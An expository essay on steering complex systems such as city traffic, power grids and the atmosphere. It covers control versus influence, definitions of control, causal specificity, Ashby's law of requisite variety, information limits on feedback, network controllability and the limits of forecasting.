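# Influence and control in steering complex systems

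## Control, influence and complexity: the basic ideas

Steering a system means deliberately trying to move it towards some outcomes and away from others. Someone who controls a system can determine what it does, as a driver does with a car, while someone who influences it can only change what it is likely to do, as a government does when it subsidises electric cars. Engineers have a mature theory of control for systems such as autopilots and chemical plants. Cities, economies and ecosystems are harder to steer, partly because their many parts respond to one another in ways that nobody planned. Much of what people value in them also comes from this unplanned activity, so controlling a city tightly enough to make it predictable might make it a worse place to live.

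### City traffic as a complex system

The *state* of a large city's traffic is its full condition at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle, each driver's destination and the colour of every signal. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through over a period, for example from six to ten on a weekday morning. Nobody could write down either one, so traffic engineers work with a few large-scale quantities, such as the number of vehicles per kilometre and the average speed on each main road, and ignore the finer detail. This is called *coarse-graining*.

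*Feedback* occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. Negative feedback shrinks a disturbance. When a main road slows, for example, some drivers turn off it and the traffic recovers a little. Positive feedback enlarges a disturbance. A tap on the brakes has no consequences on an empty road, but on a road close to its capacity it makes the next driver brake harder, and the one behind harder still, until vehicles a kilometre back come to a halt.

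Because of these feedbacks, traffic tends to settle into a few recognisable patterns, including free flow and solid jams. Free flow resumes after a small disturbance, and a jam can persist after its cause has gone because vehicles keep arriving at its tail. Each pattern is an *attractor*, a set of states towards which a system tends and to which it returns after small disturbances. If a system has several attractors, the one it reaches depends on its history. Traffic can settle into different patterns on two mornings with the same number of cars because a badly timed breakdown happened on one of them. A few systems also have an *absorbing state*, which they can enter but never leave. The standard example is the extinction of a species.

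*Chaos*, in the technical sense, is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the traffic on two mornings differs at first by an amount $d_0$, then after a time $t$ it differs by roughly $d_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every five minutes, an error of one metre in the position of one car grows to about four kilometres after an hour, or twelve doublings. The growth eventually stops because the error cannot exceed the size of the city. Forecasts can fail even when the rules involve no randomness, because nobody measures the starting state exactly.

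A *complex system* has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can infer from the parts studied separately. In *Challenges in Complex Systems Science*, San Miguel, Johnson and colleagues (2012) contrast this with a system that is merely complicated. A modern airliner has millions of parts and tens of millions of lines of software, but each component has a definite role and behaves in a well-understood way. In a complex system, simple individual interactions can still produce a surprising collective result. The contrast is useful, but San Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a definition. They instead list reasons why a system may count as complex, including interacting autonomous agents, as in road traffic, and sensitivity to starting conditions, as in traffic jams.

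### Three grades of steering

The same work distinguishes strong control from weak control. In strong control, the controller tries to make the system's trajectory follow a chosen track or reach a chosen target. In weak control, the controller tries to shape the probability distribution over trajectories, without determining which one the system takes. Plainer names for the two are *control of outcomes* and *control of odds*.

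A city with control of outcomes over its traffic could decide which vehicle crosses which bridge at 8:15 and make this happen even if a lorry broke down on the approach. With control of odds, it could use a toll to limit jams on the main bridge to at most one weekday in twenty, but it could not choose which days the jams happen or who gets caught in them.

San Miguel and colleagues argue that chaos can make the odds of different outcomes easier to control, even though it makes any particular outcome harder to control. Holding a chaotic system to one trajectory generally requires correcting errors faster than they grow, which may demand unrealistically detailed observation and quick responses. But chaos, like randomness, also tends to make the starting state irrelevant in the long run. If the city keeps the same tolls, signal timings and road layout for a few hundred mornings, the exact position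 of the cars on the first morning no longer affects how often the bridge jams. The long-run share of time that the system spends in each kind of state, wherever it began, is called its *stationary distribution*. Rules and prices determine that distribution, and they change slowly enough for an authority to adjust them.

San Miguel and colleagues use electricity supply as one example. Wind power fluctuates, and no operator can schedule every kettle and battery in a country to match it. They propose a price that varies in real time, with devices that draw power when it is cheap and return it when it is expensive. Such a grid would be stable if large fluctuations almost never happened, even if smaller ones continued.

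They also see a political advantage in controlling odds rather than individual trajectories. It may need much less detailed surveillance, so a free society might accept it more easily. The point about surveillance seems right, but a scheme that needs less information can still be unfair. A toll, for example, can meet its congestion target by pricing poorer drivers off the road.

The argument's main result, a single distribution that shifts smoothly as the controller adjusts the settings, holds only under particular mathematical conditions. A large system whose parts depend strongly on one another may have several long-run patterns of behaviour, each with its own statistics, and a small change in the settings can then tip it from one to another. San Miguel and colleagues say that how these patterns vary with the settings is a fairly open question. They were writing a research agenda for FuturICT,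 a proposed programme that joined computing to social science, so their remarks on finance or social unrest are proposals for research, not reports of success.

Most people who try to steer a complex system have neither form of control. A newspaper columnist who urges readers to cycle to work may make a jam on the bridge slightly less likely, but she cannot choose which mornings have a jam or how often jams happen. She has *influence*, which means she changes the probability of an outcome without being able to set the outcome or the distribution.

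Each of the three grades includes the ones below it. Anyone who can choose the outcome can also set the odds, for example by tossing a suitably weighted coin and producing the outcome assigned to the side that lands up. Anyone who can set the odds can also change them. The reverse does not hold in either case. The boundary between control of the odds and influence is blurred, though, because the range of odds someone can set may be wide or narrow. A city whose toll can bring the chance of a jam anywhere between 2% and 60% has real control of the odds. If the toll can only shift the chance between 50% and 52%, "influence" is the more accurate word, even though the city can choose any value in that range.

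### Two definitions of control

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an agent controls a thing if the agent can drive it into whichever of its normal states the agent wants. Under this definition, rain affects traffic but does not control it, because rain doesn't want anything. The definition covers only normal states, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. But the agent must be able to produce the full range of those states. A person who could turn a car left but never right would not control it, even if the left turns always worked.

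Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. They wrote for a debate about whether people might lose control to AI systems, and they complain that contributors to it seldom say what control is. Older definitions from engineering did not suit them. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system towards a purpose, and later textbooks describe it as manipulating an input to obtain a desired output. But a schoolteacher can be in control of a class without having an input to manipulate in that sense.

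They also require that the goal not be a foregone conclusion, so a person who hopes for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Success by luck doesn't count either, so a person who sets out to win a fair lottery and wins does not control the result, because they had no way of winning reliably.

A complex system can be under control by one of the two definitions but not by the other. Suppose a city aims for cross-town journeys to take under an hour on 95% of weekdays, and meets that goal year after year through tolls and signal timing. By Dennett's definition the city does not control its traffic, because it cannot put the traffic into whichever of its normal states it likes. Chin and colleagues could say that the city is in control. They allow quantitative standards of this kind, and mention equipment that must stay within its operating conditions 95% of the time. They also hold that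 control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A city can therefore give up on directing individual cars and still control journey times. Of the three grades, Dennett's definition describes control of outcomes, while theirs also covers a good deal of control of odds.

Under the wider definition, an agent with sufficiently modest goals can be in control of almost anything, because the agent picks the goals. The traffic office, for example, could claim control by aiming only for journeys under three hours. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, and the rule against foregone conclusions excludes only goals that would come about anyway. Dennett's test is less open to this problem because the range of states depends on the thing being controlled, not on the agent's goals, although someone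 still has to decide which states are normal. A claim to control a complex system is therefore hard to assess until the claimant has named the goal.

Some theorists reject the vocabulary of control. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never command it. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions in this way is very close to what they call indirect control through constraints and incentives, and that the disagreement is in a sense about framing. This reply is only partly convincing, because how predictably a given system responds to intervention is a question of fact. If a city knows roughly how drivers will respond to a toll, the toll gives it some control over the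 odds, but if it can't predict their response, it is only perturbing the traffic.

### Measuring the difference

The gap between control and influence can be quantified. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who treats causes as things one could in principle intervene on to change their effects. A cause is *specific* to its effect to the extent that different settings of the cause produce different states of the effect. The main power switch for a city's traffic signals has low specificity because it can only turn them on or off. Their timing plan has thousands of settings, many of which produce noticeably different traffic flows. Both affect how traffic moves, but only the timing plan is much use for steering it.

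Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this into a quantity with the help of information theory. They measure how much an intervention on the cause tells an observer about the effect. The word "intervention" matters. Umbrellas go with traffic jams, since rain brings out both, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day would not slow a single car. The calculation starts from uncertainty, or entropy, which for an outcome with probabilities $p_i$ is

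$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. The specificity of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ is then the average reduction in uncertainty about $E$ that comes from learning how someone has set $C$:

$$I(C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

If a switch fully determines whether a bridge jams, and an operator turns it on half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the bridge will jam. Observing the switch removes all of that uncertainty, so the switch carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, the most any cause can carry when there are only two possible outcomes.

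With a weaker switch, the bridge stays clear with probability 50% when the switch is off and 60% when it is on. The operator again turns it on half the time, so the bridge stays clear on 55% of mornings. Without knowing the switch's position, the uncertainty about the bridge is 0.9928 bits. With that knowledge, it is 1 bit when the switch is off and 0.9710 bits when it is on, an average of 0.9855. The difference, about 0.007 bits, is the information the switch carries about the bridge, and it is less than a hundredth of what the full switch carries.

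| Switch | Share of time on | Chance of a clear bridge, off → on | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 0% → 100% | 1 bit |
| Full | 1% | 0% → 100% | 0.08 bits |
| Weak | 50% | 50% → 60% | 0.007 bits |
| Very weak | 50% | 50% → 51% | 0.00007 bits |

The full switch that is on only 1% of the time has the same power over the bridge as the other full switch, but it scores far lower because an outcome that hardly ever varies leaves little to explain. More generally, Griffiths and colleagues argue that the specificity of a cause is well defined only relative to a probability distribution over its settings. The choice of distribution also matters in their simple model comparing coding DNA with other factors in the production of messenger RNA. As *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out, Griffiths and colleagues count the variation that actually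 occurs, while the philosopher Marcel Weber counts what is biologically normal, so the same causes receive different scores. For questions about steering, it usually makes sense to choose the distribution that gives the highest score, because control depends on what an agent could do, not on how often the agent does it.

Bourrat (2019) raises a second caveat in *Variation of Information as a Measure of One-to-One Causal Specificity*. He argues that "specificity" covers at least two ideas and that most existing measures capture only one. His own measure concerns how closely cause and effect match one to one. A dial with a hundred positions, fifty of which clear the bridge and fifty of which jam it, can carry a full bit of information about whether the bridge is clear, yet be far from a one-to-one match. The extra positions do not hinder an agent who only wants the bridge clear.

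### Why weak influence can matter

An influence of 0.007 bits can be important, because the measure doesn't account for what the outcome is worth. A light switch carries a full bit even though it saves no lives. Suppose a repair raises the chance that a dam survives a storm from 50% to 60%, and 20,000 people below it would die if it failed. The repair saves 2,000 lives in expectation.

The two quantities also shrink at different rates. When a cause shifts a probability slightly, its expected benefit is proportional to the shift, but its information is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. Cutting the shift from ten percentage points to one leaves a tenth of the benefit and only about a hundredth of the information. A measure of control therefore greatly understates how much weak influence matters to someone deciding whether to act.

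Repetition can turn influence into something close to control. Suppose each of 10,000 junctions has a 50% chance of getting through the morning without a queue, and a new timing plan raises that chance to 60%. If the junctions are independent, the number that stay clear will rise from very near 5,000 to very near 6,000, with chance variation of about 50 either way. The traffic office can therefore set the total to within a few per cent without being able to predict what will happen at any one junction. In a complex system, however, junctions are rarely independent. A queue at one blocks the next, so chance variations no longer cancel out, and the total can vary almost as much, in proportion, as its parts.

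All this assumes that the agent knows whether its action makes the outcome more or less likely. The score in bits would be the same if the repair lowered the dam's chances by ten points instead of raising them. An engineer who could not tell which it did would have no reason to order the repair, however many lives were at stake.

### Three senses of essential complexity

Whether strong control over a city's traffic would destroy something valuable depends on what the valuable thing is. *Essential complexity* here means the features that make a complex system worth keeping as it is. The term has at least three senses, though this division is provisional and not based on an established theory.

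In its simplest sense, complexity is variety of behaviour. On an ordinary morning people travel by many routes, at many times and by several means, and an observer could measure the spread with the entropy formula used to measure uncertainty. Variety is only a count of differences, and some of it is worthless, such as the variety added by faulty traffic signals that change at random.

Variety can also be valuable as a means to an end. When the main bridge closes, a city copes better if its drivers already know a dozen other ways across the river than if everyone has always used the bridge. A planner could in principle replace this variety with something else that did the same job, such as a second bridge kept in reserve.

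The choices of agents inside the system are different again. A commuter who decides to leave late and take the river road is exercising a freedom, and the value of that freedom does not depend on whether the decision makes traffic more varied or helps the city cope with accidents.

A system can lose its variety, its functions or its members' freedom to choose without losing all three. A computer that assigned every driver a route by lottery would preserve variety and perhaps resilience, but remove choice. If everyone in a city freely chose the same motorway, there would be plenty of choice but little variety, and an overturned lorry would cause serious disruption. A toll changes the odds that drivers will take a route and leaves each of them free to pay or not, but it may still reduce traffic on the back roads that the city needs when the bridge is shut. Whether a complex system can be steered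 without spoiling it may therefore have different answers for its variety, its functions and the people who make choices inside it.

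## What a controller needs: responses, information and access

To control traffic on its roads, a traffic office needs enough different responses to deal with whatever might go wrong, enough information to pick the right one, and a way to make its responses reach the parts of the traffic that matter. Each requirement has its own mathematical theory, and the limits apply however clever the controller is.

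### Enough responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, worked out how many responses a controller needs. He imagined a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome.

Suppose eight kinds of disruption can affect the roads into a city, and the traffic office has two signal plans. The letters stand for the resulting traffic patterns.

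| Disruption | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e |
| 2 | **b** | f |
| 3 | **c** | g |
| 4 | **d** | h |
| 5 | e | **a** |
| 6 | f | **b** |
| 7 | g | **c** |
| 8 | h | **d** |

If the office always used plan A, it would get eight different patterns. By switching to plan B for disruptions 5 to 8, it gets only four. No rule can do better with two plans, because any rule has to use one of them for at least four of the eight disruptions. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so those four disruptions must lead to four different outcomes. The same argument works for any numbers. With $|D|$ disturbances and $|R|$ responses, the number of outcomes $|O|$ satisfies

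$$|O| \ge \frac{|D|}{|R|}$$

Ashby used *variety* to mean the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which turns the division into a subtraction. Eight disruptions are 3 bits of variety and two plans are 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain in the outcome. To hold the traffic to a single pattern, the office would need eight plans. This limit is called the *law of requisite variety*. It gives the minimum variety left in the outcome, and a controller can easily do worse. For example, if plan B had the same effects as plan A, the office would gain nothing from it.

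The argument relies heavily on the assumption about columns, which means that every disturbance changes the outcome unless R counteracts it. Real systems often absorb disturbances without help. A lorry that breaks down at midnight, or an hour later, may have no effect on the morning rush. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, allows for this by subtracting a further constant $K$ for passive *buffering*. Wide hard shoulders, for example, reduce the number of plans that a traffic office needs.

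Disturbances are also harder to count in a real city than in a table. Ashby accepted that variety depends on what the observer can tell apart, so an office that only needs to know whether the bridge is open might treat patterns a to d as one outcome. The counts also leave out scale. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) proposes a more general law in which large disturbances require large-scale responses and small ones require small-scale responses. The body defends against infection at several scales in this way, from the skin, which keeps out almost everything, to immune cells that identify a pathogen by its molecules.

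Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control. They add that control depends in practice on how much power a controller has, how often it can intervene, and whether it would decide to use that power. If a council may legally close a road but no councillor would ever vote to do so, the council has one fewer response than its legal powers suggest.

### Enough information

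In Ashby's game R always sees what D has done. To find out what happens when R sees less, one can replace the counts with entropies, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) does. Within a column each disturbance has its own outcome, so for a given response the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance. Learning the response cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, and it follows that

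$$H(O) \ge H(D) - H(R) + H(R \mid D)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about R's response that remains once the disturbance is known. If the office follows a fixed rule and sees each disruption clearly, this term is zero and the law is the same as before. If it picks a plan by tossing a coin, the term is 1 bit. With eight equally likely disruptions, the outcome then has at least 3 bits of uncertainty, the same as if the office had done nothing. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which applies the law to the human body, treats this term as a lack of "requisite knowledge", or knowledge of which action suits which disturbance.

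Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a price on such knowledge. They compare two kinds of controller. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system, while a *closed-loop* controller looks first and chooses its action accordingly, which is what engineers call feedback control. If $X$ is the state of the system and $C$ the state of the controller, then the uncertainty that each kind can remove satisfies

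$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

$I(X;C)$ is the information, in bits, that the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without that information.

Their simplest example has two states, like a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. Suppose a person in another room has a button that switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on. Pressing it without looking leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off. One look provides 1 bit of information, which is enough for the person to make sure the lamp is off. If they misread the lamp one time in ten, the look provides only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. With an "off" button, they wouldn't need to look, because it leaves the lamp off whatever state it was in before.

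A controller can fall short of the bound if it uses its information badly. In a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Control Systems*, Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures how far a quantity is from its target and subtracts the measured error. If the measurement noise is as large as the typical error, the reading provides half a bit of information about the error, but subtracting the full reading removes no uncertainty because it replaces the original error with the measurement error. Subtracting half the reading removes the full half bit of uncertainty.

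The follow-up also defines the open-loop term precisely, as the most entropy that blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of four states. One button sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. A second button sends 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Either button, pressed blind, removes only half a bit. But a controller that first learns 1 bit, which pair the system is in, can press the right button and always bring it to state 1. That removes 2 bits, more than the half bit from blind action plus the 1 bit learned. The bound still holds because the open-loop term is a full bit, which is what the first button removes from a system equally likely to be in state 1 or 2.

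*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the bound covers a single action. A controller that acts repeatedly can gather new information each time, and in a chaotic system it must do so because old information goes out of date. For a simple chaotic equation in one variable, Touchette and Lloyd show that if errors grow whichever action the controller takes, it must gather information at least as fast as the errors grow. If errors double every five minutes, the controller needs at least one bit every five minutes just to stop its uncertainty from increasing.

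Removing uncertainty is also only part of control, as Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge. Someone who wants the lamp on but reliably turns it off has removed all uncertainty about its state.

### Whether a controller needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, offered a proof of what is now known as the good regulator theorem. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. A regulator is as successful as possible if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Some successful regulators choose at random between responses that work equally well, but the simplest ones give one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a "model" because it maps states to responses, so the theorem doesn't show that a controller must contain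 a model of the system in the usual sense.

This is much less than the title suggests. By this standard, the rule "plan A for disruptions 1 to 4, plan B for the rest" is a model of the disruptions, although it contains nothing about their causes or effects. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that it therefore doesn't establish that *every* good regulator is a model, and they credit earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with the same observation. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no controller of a city or an economy has.

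Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of thermostat and room that the pair never leaves once inside it. Suppose that within this set the thermostat heats only when the room is between 19 and 23 degrees. An observer can then interpret the heating state as a belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently as the thermostat acts and receives new readings. The result holds for every good regulator in their framework, including those that sense only part of their environment. However, the framework is deterministic, and they say that extending it to random systems is not obvious.

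Because the theorem is so general, some of the models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so under the theorem, an observer can credit it with a belief about the door, but the belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues discuss a related result by Baltieri and colleagues (2025), which requires the controller to observe the whole system.

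A controller's responses have to fit the disturbances it meets, but a designer may be able to achieve that by trial and error or by relying on the system's own dynamics. Virgo and colleagues therefore seem right to reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must begin with building a model.

### Enough access

The person with the flip button can put the lamp into either state, but only a person who can also see the lamp can make use of this. Access and information are therefore separate requirements. Engineers call a system *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, and the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for this in the early 1960s. It applies to linear systems, in which the rate of change of the state $x$ is

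$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the variables affect one another, $u$ is the controller's input, and $B$ describes where the input enters. A system with $N$ variables is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{N-1}B]$ has rank $N$, meaning it has $N$ linearly independent columns. The first block contains the directions in which the input immediately pushes the system, and the later blocks contain the directions in which the system's dynamics carry that push.

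Two water tanks under one tap make a simple example. Suppose each tank drains at a rate equal to its own level, so that $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + u$ and $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + u$. Kalman's matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second column is just the first with its sign reversed, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The tap raises both levels together, and nothing anyone does with it can affect the difference between them. If the second tank drains twice as fast, the matrix becomes

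$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2. In theory, one tap can now bring the two tanks to any pair of levels, because water added earlier affects each tank's level differently. However, the test assumes that the tap can also remove water.

For a large network, such as a web of genes or companies, researchers may know which parts affect which but not how strongly. In *Controllability of Complex Networks* (2011), Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási treat every unknown strength as a free parameter and find the smallest number of *driver nodes*, the parts that need their own input for the network to be controllable. Schoenenberger and Tanase explain and apply this method in *Controlling Complex Policy Problems* (2017).

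The answer comes from a *maximum matching*, the largest set of arrows in the network in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is matched if one of these arrows points to it, and every unmatched node needs its own input. With $|M^*|$ matched nodes out of $N$, the number of driver nodes is

$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|, 1)$$

Roughly, each node can pass independent control to only one other. In a chain of five nodes, each affecting the next, four are matched, so an input at the head controls the whole chain. A hub that affects four other nodes can influence all of them but cannot steer each one independently. Only one of the four can be matched, so the network needs four drivers, the hub and three of the nodes it affects.

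This count depends heavily on whether the network includes each node's effect on itself. Most real quantities decay or grow by themselves, as the water in the tanks does. A node that affects itself has an arrow to itself, which a matching can use. If all five nodes in the hub network have such an arrow, all five are matched and the number of drivers falls from four to one. One driver can control the nodes separately because they decay at different rates, just as the tanks drained at different rates.

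A low count doesn't make control easy, either. Suppose the tanks start level and drain at nearly the same rate, with coefficients of 1 and 1.01 per hour. The pair passes Kalman's test. But the gap between the levels, $y = x_1 - x_2$, obeys

$$\dot{y} = -y + 0.01\,x_2$$

so to open a gap of one metre within an hour, the water in the second tank would have to be at least a hundred metres deep on average. Halving the difference in drainage rates would double that depth. Rank is a yes-or-no property, and it gives no indication of the effort or energy that control would take.

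Another weakness is that the test assumes linearity. Analysts usually approximate a nonlinear system by a linear one near an equilibrium, and the approximation may fail once the system moves far away. The test may therefore be unreliable for distant states, even though it is meant to show that the controller can reach any state.

Full controllability is also more than most people want. Coraggio, Salzano and di Bernardo (2025), in *Controlling Complex Systems*, describe the usual aim as a particular collective behaviour, such as getting all the generators in a power grid to run in step. They add that very few individuals can coordinate a whole biological group.

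### Steering the World Dynamics model

Schoenenberger and Tanase applied the driver-node method to World Dynamics, Jay Forrester's 1971 computer model of population, capital, agriculture, pollution and natural resources. They turned a slightly simplified version into a network of 64 variables and 93 arrows. According to the method, the network is controllable with a minimum of 34 driver nodes, so controlling 53% of the variables is enough to steer the whole model to any state.

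This result is not a practical guide to steering the world, partly because 53% is a large share. The 34 drivers always include all of the model's fixed parameters, because nothing else in the model affects them. These parameters include the Earth's land area, the initial population and the initial stock of natural resources. No government can change the starting values.

The phrase "any state" is also misleading. Only five of the 64 variables are *stocks*, quantities that accumulate over time, and the model calculates most of the others from the stocks and the parameters. Arbitrary values for all 64 would usually contradict the model's equations. For example, nobody can set births freely after fixing the population and everything else that determines births.

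Schoenenberger and Tanase acknowledge that their method uses only the structure of the model, and they warn that the necessary changes might be too large for anyone to carry out. They also call the linear approximation a strong assumption. It looks especially doubtful here because population overshoots and then declines in their standard run of the model, which is not how a system near equilibrium behaves.

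They also ranked the variables by how much of the network each could control alone, and the best could control 44%. In a small test, they raised four of the top-ranked variables by 10%, one at a time, and did the same with the four lowest-ranked. Judging by eye, they saw clear changes in the stocks in the first case and none in the second. Raising the normal rate of capital investment turned the overshoot and decline into a damped oscillation. But all four low-ranked variables concern quality of life, which the network treats almost entirely as a result of other things, so their lack of effect on population is unsurprising.

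The exercise is a quick way to find promising places to intervene in a model, which is how Schoenenberger and Tanase recommend using it. Whether those places also exist in the real system depends on whether Forrester's model has the right causal links, which the method cannot check.

### Controllers smaller than the system they steer

Anyone who steers a city or an economy is a small part of it. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) generalises Ashby's law into the claim that an efficient controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Taken literally, this would make it impossible for a part to control the whole efficiently. But Ashby's law compares the number of responses a controller has with the number of disturbances it must cancel, which may be far fewer than the system's possible states. The law also allows for more than one acceptable outcome.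 For example, a transport office with ten responses to a thousand disturbances must accept at least a hundred different outcomes. It can accept them if its only goal is to keep journeys under an hour and all of those outcomes do so.

The limits on information are harder to overcome. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each either on or off, and ten of them form the controller. Those ten have $2^{10}$ possible configurations, so they can hold at most 10 bits about the other 990. If the 990 are independent and equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip them or leave them alone, one round of control removes at most 10 of their 990 bits of uncertainty. The controller can repeat the process, but only by overwriting the information it held before. If the rest of the system produces more than 10 bits of new uncertainty a round, the controller can't remove it as fast as it appears.

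A small controller therefore does best with actions that work without observing the system, like the "off" button. A speed bump slows every car whether or not anyone is watching the road. The controller can also steer by coarse-grained quantities such as average speed. Coraggio and colleagues describe this as an emerging approach for systems with very large numbers of agents.

Another option is to use many small controllers, each with its own view of local conditions. Ashby thought that a team of $n$ people might regulate up to $n$ times as much as one person, if it was well organised. A thousand traffic wardens who can each stop or wave on the cars at their own junction have $2^{1000}$ joint responses. If a flood closes half the city and they must all follow a single order to stop or go, they have only two joint responses.

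## How far ahead a complex system can be simulated

A controller choosing between several responses needs to know what each would do. A traffic office with a good computer model of its city can test ten toll schemes in it and adopt the one that works best. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the model stays accurate. Small errors in the starting state grow, and in some systems more precise measurements stop helping after a point. Even with a perfect model and perfect measurements, computing the result might take as long as waiting for it to happen. The evidence on error growth comes mostly from weather forecasting, because meteorologists check their predictions against the atmosphere every day.

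### Error growth

A forecast of a chaotic system is useful until its initial error $\delta$, growing exponentially at the rate $\lambda$ (the Lyapunov exponent), reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the forecast horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1,000 times smaller than the tolerance, it reaches the tolerance after about ten doublings, or 20 days. If instruments improve by another factor of 1,000, the initial error is a millionth of the tolerance and the horizon is about 40 days. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error therefore adds only about 20 days.

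The horizon also depends heavily on how fast errors grow, and estimates of that rate for the atmosphere vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim measured a doubling time of about one day in GraphCast, a recent machine-learning model. If errors can grow a thousandfold before a forecast fails, the horizon is 50 days at Charney's rate and 10 days at GraphCast's.

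The formula uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is a long-run average, so errors grow faster than this rate in some weather and slower in other weather. The formula also applies only while the error is small, and only if small errors grow at the same rate as even smaller ones, which seems to be false in the atmosphere.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, argued that better measurement might eventually stop extending forecasts. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that observers could not tell some deterministic fluids from random ones. Within a fixed time, two almost identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two states picked at random, however small the initial difference.

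His reasoning depends on the range of sizes of motion in the atmosphere, from weather systems thousands of kilometres wide down to gusts of wind. An error in the smallest motions soon disturbs slightly larger ones, which disturb larger ones still. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so the error passes through the small scales quickly. If it takes a time $T_0$ to pass through the largest scale, and each halving of scale multiplies this time by $r$, the total is

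$$T = T_0(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T_0}{1-r}$$

In a standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the difference in wind speed across an eddy of width $L$ is roughly proportional to $L^{1/3}$. The eddy's turnover time is its width divided by this speed, so it is proportional to $L^{2/3}$. Halving the width therefore multiplies the time by $r = 2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63, and the sum is about $2.7\,T_0$. If an error takes five days to pass through the largest scale, the horizon is about 13.5 days.

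Most of that time comes from the first few terms. A forecaster who gets the three largest scales right has a horizon of about $2.0\,T_0$. Getting the ten largest right extends it to $2.68\,T_0$, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only about 1%. Physics in Action's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?* gives rough figures for the same effect. Refining a forecast's resolution from 100 km to 50 km might gain a day, from 50 km to 25 km half a day, and from 10 km to 5 km only three hours.

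The sum is finite only if $r$ is less than 1. In flows where eddies of every size turn over in the same time, each halving adds as much time as the last, so better measurement extends the forecast indefinitely. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) reports that turbulence models suggest an intrinsic limit to predictability in three-dimensional flow but not in two-dimensional flow. The atmosphere resembles the two-dimensional case only at scales above about 400 km. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains that the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that it combined a two-dimensional equation with an energy pattern typical of three-dimensional turbulence.

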